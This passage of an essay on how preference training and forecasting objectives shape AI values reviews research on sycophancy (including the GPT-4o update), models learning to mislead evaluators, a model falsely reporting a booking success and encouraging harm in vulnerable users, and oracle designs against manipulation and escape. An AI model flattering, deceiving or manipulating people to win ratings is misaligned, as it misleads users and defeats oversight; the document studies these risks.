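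Their test also consisted of single choices between two written options, and the models were too small for long tasks with real tools. A stronger test would give larger versions of the four models the same long task. The task would include chances to gain resources or avoid correction, which the prompt would not mention. If the models still differed across many kinds of task in whether they took those chances, their training text would have given them something closer to a learned goal than to a default answer.

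## What values do feedback and written rules add?

A base model takes its default answers from its training text, but most people use chat models, which are trained further to behave as somebody would like. Values enter through this further training, though it's harder to tell which ones, because preference training puts people's ratings through two calculations before they affect the model, and both change the ratings.

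### From a rater's choice to a model's answers

The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has four steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater reads both and picks one.
3. Engineers train a reward model on many such choices, so that it gives higher scores to the kind of answer raters pick.
4. They adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for departing from the model they started with.

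Step 3 usually relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If r(y) is the score of answer y, then

P(raters pick y over y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))).

The difference between two scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds that raters pick one answer over the other. Suppose a user shares a weak poem and says it is ready to publish. One answer agrees and praises the poem, and the other points out its faults. If raters pick the flattering answer 60% of the time, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and its score is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

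Step 4 maximises

average score of the model's answers − λ × distance from the original model.

Here λ is the penalty weight. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers that the new model gives. It is zero if training has changed nothing. This problem has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to study what preference training does to a model:

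new probability of y = old probability of y × e^(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a penalty weight of 0.1, an advantage of ln 1.5 multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If the original model flattered and criticised equally often, the new one flatters 98% of the time.

| Penalty weight λ | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Flattery after training, if it began at 50% | Flattery after training, if it began at 5% |
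|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 75% |

Pretraining on text in which 60% of writers say "yes" gives a model that outputs "yes" 60% of the time. Preference training can raise the same 60% to nearly 100%. The size of the increase depends on λ, which engineers may choose for other reasons, such as keeping training stable.

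The formula also treats two different situations as one. Raters might pick the flattering poem review 60% of the time because each of them chooses inconsistently, or because six in ten always want praise and the other four never do. The score advantage is ln 1.5 either way. In the second case, at a penalty weight of 0.1, the four in ten who never want praise would get the answer they want 2% of the time. This may partly explain why the chat models in earlier surveys put nearly all their probability on one answer where people disagree.

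Actual training only approximates this solution, because the reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and engineers stop training before reaching the optimum. The direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

### When agreeing scores higher than correcting

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Shapira and colleagues ask when preference training will increase it. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they divide the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Let r be an answer's score and λ the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model. Training makes agreement more common exactly when the average of e^(r/λ) is higher among the agreeing answers, with each answer weighted by how often the original model gives it. If the penalty is heavy, so that the model changes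 little, the condition amounts to comparing the average scores of the two groups.

A light penalty can reverse the result, because the exponential then gives a few very high scores far more weight than the rest. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while 99% of the agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1%, which are unusually charming, score 2. With λ = 1, a model that began with an even split ends up agreeing 28% of the time. With λ = 0.1, it agrees more than 99% of the time, nearly always in the charming way. A developer who checked only the average scores, 1 for correcting and 0.02 for agreeing, would have expected the model to correct more often than agree.

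Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a mistaken suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

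So these reward models favoured the truth on most questions, and optimising against them made the model more accurate on those questions. The problem is limited to a large minority of prompts, but users cannot tell which ones.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but haven't tested, that ratings from the person who wrote the prompt produce more sycophancy than ratings from somebody else. A rater who shares the user's mistake will prefer the answer that agrees with it, and the user is the most likely rater to hold that mistake. The conjecture applies directly to the thumbs-up button in a chat product.

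Their remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the poem example, subtracting ln 1.5 from the flattering answer's score cancels its advantage and leaves the model unchanged. The remedy requires a program that can reliably detect agreement, even when an answer agrees only by omission. It also requires someone to decide which beliefs are false, which is much harder for beliefs about a poem than for beliefs about the capital of France.

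### The GPT-4o update

The route planner in Karnofsky's example compares routes, not the effects its display has on the driver. Preference training, however, scores answers based on how people reacted to them. An answer can get a good reaction by being correct, but also by flattering the reader or hiding a mistake, and training reinforces whatever earned the score. So training meant to give a model values can also teach it to influence people in these ways.

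The best-known case is the update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. By OpenAI's count, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

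OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, attributed the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

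This is the company's early assessment of its own product. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data, and OpenAI doesn't describe any experiment that varied only the ratings. The explanation still fits the arithmetic above, in which a small preference for flattery is enough if nothing else in the reward opposes it. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, as saying that any use of thumbs-up data is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

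OpenAI's testing before release missed the problem for a related reason. The automated tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small trial also went well because the users liked the model, but testing whether a model pleases users can't reveal the problem if the model has learned to please them. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions.

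### What sycophancy does to users

People may like flattery without being harmed by it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it changes their judgement. The study first measured how often replies from 11 models, made by seven developers, approved of what a user had done. The replies approved in 51% of cases on 2,000 posts in which people had asked a Reddit forum whether they were in the wrong and the community had decided that they were. They approved in 47% of cases on 6,560 statements describing harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Newer systems have since replaced some of these models, including GPT-4o, so current rates may differ.

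In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model for eight turns. Half talked to a model that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial products do, and half to one that challenged them. On a seven-point scale, the first group was about one point more convinced that they were in the right, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

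The participants also gave higher ratings to the answers from the model that had this effect. They trusted it more, and their stated likelihood of returning to it was 13% higher. Many described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". In another of the experiments, telling people that the advice came from an AI made them rate it lower but didn't reduce its influence on them.

Cheng and colleagues compared an approving model with a disapproving one and included no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving model making people more contrite. All the participants were in the United States, and the researchers measured their intentions right after a single conversation. They also didn't test whether preference training had caused the sycophancy. But their results do show that a developer who trains on users' ratings is rewarding how users feel at the end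 of a conversation, and that these ratings leave out the other person in the conflict.

### Answers that look right

Raters can also be mistaken about facts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave two small models preference training and compared how people judged the models' answers before and after. One model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each reading answer and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

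Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading questions. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. The researchers had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model for them. People in a pilot study had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

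| Task and source of reward | Rise in answers that evaluators approved | Evaluators' error rate before training | Evaluators' error rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases, but they became better at getting wrong answers past the evaluators, who did worse than chance in the first case. The reading model learned to invent evidence or select it misleadingly. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and failed only on inputs the evaluators were unlikely to try.

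The effect would probably be smaller with careful raters, because the evaluators worked under tight time limits and the researchers built the programming reward to imitate the evaluators' shortcuts. The models were also small and are now old. But nobody in the experiment wanted a misleading model, and two of the three rewards came from ordinary human judgements.

This weakens one of the better arguments for claim B, that users can ask again when an answer is bad, because preference training can remove the signs they would use to recognise a bad answer.

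### Feedback that rewards manipulation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, went further and trained a model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, they rated the conversations, and training made the well-rated conversations more likely.

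In one setting, users asked the model to book a flight, but the booking system returned an error that they couldn't see. Users reacted badly when the model reported the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk people out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In another, users said they wanted to take drugs or hurt somebody, and gave good ratings when the model encouraged them. The model learned to do so within a few rounds.

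Not all users would reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated users into two groups. The background information suggested that users in one group were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and that users in the other were independent and would rate bad advice poorly. Even when only 2% of users were in the vulnerable group, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everybody else sensible advice. A developer who sampled conversations at random would see good behaviour in about 98% of them.

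Adding safety examples throughout training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's results on standard safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The results come from simulated users whose weaknesses the researchers chose, and hints in the background information made the vulnerable users fairly easy to recognise. The experiment shows that ratings can teach a model to manipulate selectively, but it didn't measure how often real users' ratings would do so.

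It also bears on claim A, since a model that lies to get a good rating looks much like a system with a goal. But the model may only have learned habits, such as encouraging any user whose description suggests dependence, and training may have selected these habits because they earned good ratings. The targeting fits both explanations. To tell them apart, an experimenter could write a prompt describing a dependent user who gives bad ratings to encouragement. A model that pursued approval should change its advice without further training, while a model with a habit should go on encouraging.

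### Which stage sets the values?

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that preference training often has less influence than the fine-tuning before it on a model's opinions about political and social questions, although the evidence above suggests that it has a large influence on a model's values. They took base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and trained them in the usual two stages, saving copies along the way. They asked each copy 550 questions, such as whether to stop immigration, on 11 topics and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supporting, neutral or opposed.

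Fine-tuning changed the answers quickly, and the choice of examples determined which answers became more likely. In WildChat, a set of real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, 72% of the relevant examples were neutral. In Alpaca, a set of synthetic tasks, 67% were supportive. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca raised that probability by 0.01 and the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

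Preference training on two popular datasets then made much less difference. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same stance and differed in style. When they built a dataset whose paired answers took opposite stances, a common training method called direct preference optimisation shifted the model's stance considerably. Another method, which uses the penalty described above, barely changed it.

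They call the effect of the standard datasets minimal, which seems a little strong. The shift was sizeable for some combinations of topic and training method. Support for action on climate change, for example, rose by 0.20 under one method and 0.27 under another. Their measure also covers only stances. A model could keep the same view of immigration throughout preference training and still learn to flatter, so these results don't conflict with OpenAI's account of GPT-4o.

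*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal report from Google DeepMind, gives similar evidence from much larger models. Researchers fine-tuned the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash but left out the later training stages. On tests of ethical dilemmas, cheating at programming tasks and refusing harmful requests, these models behaved very similarly to the finished products. The team warned against assuming the same for other companies' models.

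Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that removing bad examples from fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. The traits it examines in fine-tuned Gemini models include expressing negative emotions and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

OpenAI says that the ideal answers it uses for fine-tuning come from people or from existing models. WildChat's neutral tone probably comes from the OpenAI model in its conversations, which tended to avoid taking sides. A preference that raters expressed while one company trained its model can therefore reach another company's model through fine-tuning examples.

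### Reward models have leanings too

The reward model is supposed to stand in for the raters, but engineers usually build it from a pretrained language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied what the reward model inherits from that language model. In earlier work, they had used reward models to score every possible one-word answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One built from Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest. Another, which the same developer had built from Meta's Llama with the same preference data, scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

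Reward models built from Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built from Gemma did, and words about relationships lower. This difference held across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. The underlying language models differed in the same way before preference training.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both families on identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed over the first third of training and then persisted. Bringing the two families close together took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even then a gap remained between them and a third family, Qwen. The training used the LoRA shortcut, which may have helped preserve the old leanings. The test is also narrow because it used one-word answers, and most users want longer ones.

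Two developers who collect identical ratings can still end up training towards values that differ in ways neither they nor the raters chose, because they started with different base models.

### Preferences in place of values

So far "values" has meant whatever raters prefer, as it does in much of the research. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026), a review on Google's research site, examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. The reviewers argue that this risks reducing complex ideas, which depend on culture and circumstances, to choices between two options.

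*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, 2024) challenges the assumption that preferences adequately represent what people value, arguing that they fail to capture the "thick semantic content" of values. A rater who picks a critical review of a poem over a gushing one might value honesty, or might just dislike gushing prose. The comparison records the same choice in both cases, so the reward model has to infer the reason from other comparisons. A model that has learned honesty will tell a user that his business plan is failing, but one that has learned only to avoid gushing may praise the plan in a restrained tone.

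One practical argument for using preferences is that raters can compare two poem reviews in a minute, whereas they might never agree on a definition of honesty. Enough varied comparisons should show whether raters are favoring honesty or good style, but only if they include cases where the two conflict. Bhatia and colleagues report that the popular datasets contain few pairs that differ in the values they express.

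### Writing the values down

A developer can also state the reasons directly. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out principles for how its models should behave, and Anthropic has written what it calls a constitution for its Claude models. Such documents tell the public what to expect, and they also affect training. OpenAI lists agreement with the Model Spec among its reward signals, and its testers ask whether a new model reflects the Model Spec's values.

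The GPT-4o case shows how feedback can conflict with a written rule. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the update. OpenAI says it starts with the principles in the document and uses signals such as thumbs-up ratings to teach its models how to apply them. In April 2025 those ratings probably pushed the model towards sycophancy instead. OpenAI concluded that it also needed to test whether models meet its stated goals. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release.

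Constitutional AI, a method that Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in 2022, gives written rules a larger part in the feedback itself. Shapira and colleagues think their own results support methods that base feedback on explicit rules or on another model's judgement, since these needn't copy human raters' preference for agreement. But a model that acts as judge has leanings from its own pretraining, as the preference for "Love" or "Freedom" shows. Ahmed and colleagues worry that replacing human annotators with models may close off other ways for people to contest the values in these systems. Outsiders can at least read a written rule and object to it, which is hard to do with the numbers inside a reward model.

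### Does a question answerer need such a document?

Two facts count against Claim B, that nobody needs to specify values for a system without goals, as it applies to products like ChatGPT. The developers of the most widely used question-answering systems have specified values for them at length, and the GPT-4o update did harm through conversation alone.

These documents serve products, and increasingly agents, that talk to millions of people and act on their behalf. A company needs a policy on flattery because it sells a conversational partner, and it may publish the policy partly for its reputation. A document's usefulness to a developer doesn't prove that the underlying predictor needed one. Engineers score a rainfall model against rain gauges, so it doesn't have to please human raters or strike the right tone. Even a base model, which continues documents, needs no rule about how to treat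 users, because its training doesn't distinguish them from other writers.

This reply is right about the rainfall model. The mechanisms described here come from ratings and chosen examples, which prediction alone doesn't require. The reply applies less well to the system that people who make claim B usually have in mind, which answers whatever anyone asks. A base model may continue a question about chest pain with more questions, so somebody has to supply examples or a prompt to get answers. Those examples or that prompt determine whether the answer begins with a list of possible causes or with advice to call an ambulance.

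Leaving out the written rules doesn't avoid the choice of values. Bhatia and colleagues point out that the WildChat and Alpaca datasets are meant mainly to teach models to follow instructions, not to instill particular ethical values. Models trained on the two datasets still expressed different views on immigration.

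## Can a question answerer be indifferent to what its answers cause?

Karnofsky's planning tool, unlike a chat model, gets no ratings that could teach it to influence its users. Yudkowsky argued in his 2012 reply that even such a tool could give harmful answers, and that making it safe would take much the same skills as making a safe agent.

### Four unexplained components

Yudkowsky counted four components in Karnofsky's design that nobody knew how to build:

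1. One works out what the user wants.
2. One predicts the consequences of an action.
3. One searches for good plans.
4. One explains the chosen plan to the user.

He called them "magical", meaning only that nobody had yet said how they would work.

Karnofsky's pseudocode goes through every possible action, which makes the search look easier than it is. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. Fast search methods skip most routes and may accept one that is only close to the best, so the answer depends partly on the method. Yudkowsky also pointed to Rubik's Cube. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution, yet researchers needed decades to find a program that solves every position in at most 20 moves. He concluded that a planner that outdid people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs. Karnofsky, by contrast, pictured a known procedure running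 on better hardware.

Prediction and search are mainly technical problems, but the first and last components also require value judgements. Suppose a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. One drug costs £10 and leaves one patient in 50 permanently deaf, while another costs £200 and has no serious side effects. The first drug is the literal answer, but a pharmacist would guess, and a modern language model would probably predict, that most people who ask this would rather have the second. The question doesn't specify how much it is worth paying to avoid a small risk of deafness, so the system has to get that from somewhere else.

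The explanation involves similar choices because a complete one is often useless. Yudkowsky's example was the chess computer Deep Blue, whose full reason for a move is a tree of billions of possible continuations, so any summary has to leave out nearly all of it. In the patient's case, the system could say that one person in 50 goes deaf or that 98% keep their hearing. Both statements are true, but some patients would choose differently depending on which they read. The system could also put the price first and the risk in a footnote.

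Yudkowsky argued that an English instruction to give the most helpful explanation still has to be turned into something a program can calculate, and he expected most attempts to go wrong at that step.

### Three standards for a good answer

Accuracy is the most obvious standard for judging answers. In a discussion of Karnofsky's proposal, a reader imagined how it might fail when a system is asked for the cheapest cure for a patient's disease. The system tells the patient that he will die soon and that nothing can prevent it, and he despairs and kills himself. His death makes the forecast accurate and ends the disease without any spending on treatment.

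Another reader objected that a system would do this only if it accounted for the effects of its own answer, and that nobody would build it that way without a reason. This is a good defence of Karnofsky's pseudocode, which ignores the effects of its own report. The objection is less reassuring about a trained system, because training may select answers for their effects even if nobody planned it.

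A second standard is the user's understanding, under which the system would choose the explanation that brings the user's beliefs closest to the facts. But it could also do this by making the facts easier to predict, for example by persuading the patient to spend the rest of his life in bed. The standard also needs to weight beliefs by how much they matter, since learning a thousand facts about the drug's packaging would make more of the patient's beliefs true without helping him. If developers measure understanding by asking users whether an explanation satisfied them, they again face the problem of answers that merely look right.

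The third candidate is the goodness of the result, which allows useful falsehoods. A patient who tends to stop taking antibiotics early might finish the course if the system told him that missing one tablet would kill him. Somebody also has to define a good result. Yudkowsky noted that defining it as the user's happiness would push the system toward persuading the user to take drugs. A tool was supposed to avoid this problem of writing "happiness" into code.

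Combining the standards would help with the extreme cases, but someone would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a better result. Using accuracy alone requires the fewest such decisions, and it is close to what developers use when they train models to predict. It therefore matters a lot whether training for accuracy leads a system to choose its answers for their effects.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

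*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge him more interest, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also make itself wrong, as when a warning of heavy traffic leads drivers to take another route. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) argues that performative predictions are common and occur whenever a model's predictions concern people.

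Suppose a widely trusted system publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. If it announces 99%, so many customers rush to withdraw their money that a run becomes 99% likely. If it announces 30%, most customers stay calm and a run is 30% likely. Both forecasts are accurate, but their expected log losses differ:

- For 99%, the loss is −(0.99 × log 0.99 + 0.01 × log 0.01) = 0.06.
- For 30%, it is −(0.30 × log 0.30 + 0.70 × log 0.70) = 0.61.

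The first loss is lower because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. If developers publish forecasts from many versions of the system and keep the version with the lowest loss, they will tend to keep one that announces 99% and causes the run. An announcement of 1% that made a run 1% likely would also have a loss of 0.06, so the score favours forecasts that make the outcome nearly certain, whether the bank fails or survives.

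A system fitted only to past records is not selected in this way. As with pretraining texts, no forecast can change the records. The system's forecast may still cause a run if somebody publishes it, but training didn't favour the forecast for that reason. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also titled *Performative Prediction*, call these two mechanisms learning and steering.

The distinction becomes less clear when developers retrain a model on records that its earlier forecasts helped to produce. For example, a borrower's chance of default might be 24% plus one fifth of whatever the bank forecasts. A model fitted to records from before the bank used forecasts gives 24%. Once the bank acts on that figure, 28.8% of such borrowers default. Retraining raises the forecast to 28.8%, then to 29.8%, and eventually to 30%, where the forecast matches the default rate. Perdomo and colleagues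 call a model performatively stable when retraining no longer changes it.

The performatively optimal model, by contrast, has the lowest loss once its own influence is taken into account. If the bank measures squared error, the optimal forecast for this borrower is 23.3%. He then has a 28.7% chance of defaulting, so the forecast is more than five percentage points too low. But its expected squared error is 0.207, against 0.210 for the accurate forecast of 30%. The low forecast keeps his interest rate down, which makes default less likely and easier to predict.

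Ordinary retraining leads to the accurate forecast in this example, but it doesn't always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges under certain conditions, including that a small change in the model has only a limited effect on the world. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a more general result. An algorithm that learns as data arrive converges to performative stability if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

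A stable model need not be a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods for finding stable models converge to the model with the highest loss, once its influence on outcomes is counted. Accuracy checks can miss this influence too. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape events while its forecasts remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. If 99% of the bank runs forecast at 99% occurred, a regulator would still know very little about whether the forecasts had caused them.

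### When the best score goes to a false forecast

Log loss and squared error are proper scoring rules, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. But this holds only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examine what happens without that assumption, partly because people have proposed such rules as objectives for oracle AI. In their version of the bank example, a newspaper's AI announces a probability p, and the chance of a run becomes

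p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9).

The forecast is accurate when the product is zero, so 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate. The table gives the expected log loss for each, and for the forecast with the lowest loss.

| Announced probability | Chance of a run after the announcement | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.33 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.25 |

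Here, a system selected purely on its score would make a run very likely and exaggerate its probability as well.

This happens with other formulas too. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best score is almost never exactly accurate unless it gives some outcome zero probability. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, scored by a version of squared error. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities that resulted from it was 0.10, which they consider substantial. These were simple mathematical models, so the figure doesn't indicate how large a real forecasting system's errors would be.

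If there are only two outcomes and a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects them, some scoring rule will bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired. However, that rule must penalize errors exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might predict badly where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small in every case. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies two outcomes in a setting that also allows audits. It finds that standard proper rules fail to deter manipulation, but constructs a simple class of rules that discourages it.

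Changing the training procedure works better in theory. Developers can hold the outcome probabilities fixed while they adjust the forecast, then observe the new outcomes and repeat. Oesterheld and colleagues show that procedures of this kind lead to accurate forecasts under suitable conditions, without favouring one accurate forecast because it is easier to get right. (Consequence-invariant training pursues the same idea more generally.)

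The outcome can still depend on where training starts. In the newspaper's case, repeated refitting that starts at 50% moves down to 10%, while refitting that starts at 70% moves up to 90%. Neither system prefers a run, and both end up accurate, but one leaves the bank likely to fail. The engineer who picked the starting value may not have known it mattered. Indifference removes the pressure to cause a run, but someone who cares about the bank still has to check which forecast the system settled on.

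### Incentives outside the training objective

It isn't always obvious whether a training procedure rewards steering. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a simple task. A model had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But the task was designed so that if the model predicted more than 0.5 for one number, the other became less variable on the next step and therefore easier to predict. The model could exploit this by making a worse prediction now to get a better score later.

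Under ordinary training, the models almost never found the loophole. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a model in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the models often used the loophole. Each copy still learned by reducing its current error, but copies that happened to make their future easier scored better and so survived replacement.

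A second test used a game in which cooperating lost the model half a point immediately and gained it one point on the next turn. The model's objective counted only the current turn, so it should never have cooperated. Population-based training often produced cooperation anyway. Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, also produced it without a population, and in three of five runs the model kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The learner tended to repeat its previous action, so it was often cooperating again when it received the point for having cooperated the turn before, and it credited that point to the current action.

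Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news website whose recommendations changed what its readers liked and which readers came back. With population-based training, the system learned to predict clicks accurately sooner, but readers' interests also drifted further. The extra drift appeared only once accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that weaker systems couldn't exploit their influence on readers. Because the researchers built the readers to be changeable, the simulation can't establish how much a real website changes its audience, but it does show that a different selection procedure can increase the change while the stated objective stays the same.

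They tried to remove the incentive by moving each model to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that any change a model caused would benefit another model instead. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in the two simple tests, with some exceptions in small populations, but it didn't work well on the news website.

These results make it less reassuring that a training objective doesn't reward steering. A company might train ten versions of a forecasting service on old records, try them all on customers, and keep the one whose forecasts prove most accurate. Even though training never rewarded steering, the trial can select a version that happens to steer, and the effect could build up over many rounds.

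### An oracle that scores only when nobody reads it

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes the much more pessimistic assumption that the oracle is an extremely intelligent agent that pursues reward, and that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it. The paper then looks for designs in which the oracle would gain nothing by giving that answer.

The first is the counterfactual oracle, which works like this:

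1. People ask about something they will be able to measure later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle produces an answer, and a random event determines whether anyone will see it.
3. Usually people will see it. The oracle then gets no reward and shuts down before they read the answer.
4. Occasionally the answer stays hidden. An automatic system waits for the true figure and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

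Write E for the event that the answer stays hidden, and I_E for a number that is 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise. If S is a proper scoring rule, F the true figure and o the answer, the reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o).

The reward is zero whenever somebody reads the answer, so the oracle can't gain anything by influencing a reader. Its best answer is the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by tracing what can affect the reward. The state of the actual world, in which people read the answer, can't affect it.

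The drawback is that the answer describes a world slightly different from the one in which people use it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. One company would earn 6 if the forecast was hidden. If the forecast was public, the company would earn 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to forecast 6, so the company earned 7.8 when the forecast was public. Only a public forecast of 10.5 would have been correct.

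A prediction that ignores its own effects is sometimes exactly what people need. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that when we ask about future risks, we want predictions that lead us to prevent what they describe. For example, a town wants to know how bad a flood will be if nobody prepares for it. Such a prediction is much less useful to an investor who wants to know what a share price will be next month, after everyone has read the forecast.

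The design also limits which questions people can ask. If they ask whether a treatment works, someone must try the treatment whenever the answer stays hidden, or there is nothing to score the answer against. People also can't respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world shaped by the second one's answer. Learning is slow too, because if one answer in 100 stays hidden, the oracle gets useful feedback on only one question in 100. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which answers go unread only inside the system's planning model, so people needn't withhold any real answers.

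### An oracle with a short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a list of answers that people have judged safe. The list can be as short as "yes" and "no". The oracle's reward must depend on the current answer alone, or it might give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

People always see these answers, so a forecast can still come true because people act on it. If the oracle names the share that will rise most this week, investors may buy it and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which telling people the answer doesn't change which answer is best. For a question about which research project to fund, they suggest funding both the oracle's choice and another chosen at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.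 People can compare the two projects by any standard they like, which allows quite subtle questions but puts their values into the reward.

The main drawback is that the oracle can only choose from answers people have already listed. Suppose people are confident that no five-bit message could be dangerous. Five bits allow 32 answers, which is enough to pick a drug from a list but not to describe an unknown drug or explain the choice. Two oracles with five bits each could together choose among 1,024 answers, but if people can score the messages only after combining them, the oracles might jointly produce a dangerous answer.

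Neither design supports claim A, because both assume that the oracle has a goal and only change what earns it reward. They give claim B some support. People could get accurate profit forecasts from a counterfactual oracle without teaching it what they value, as long as they chose the questions and measurements carefully. This depends on the oracle pursuing the reward. If training had produced a different goal, such as getting released for its own sake, occasionally hiding an answer wouldn't remove the incentive to manipulate readers.

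### Forecasting what each option would cause

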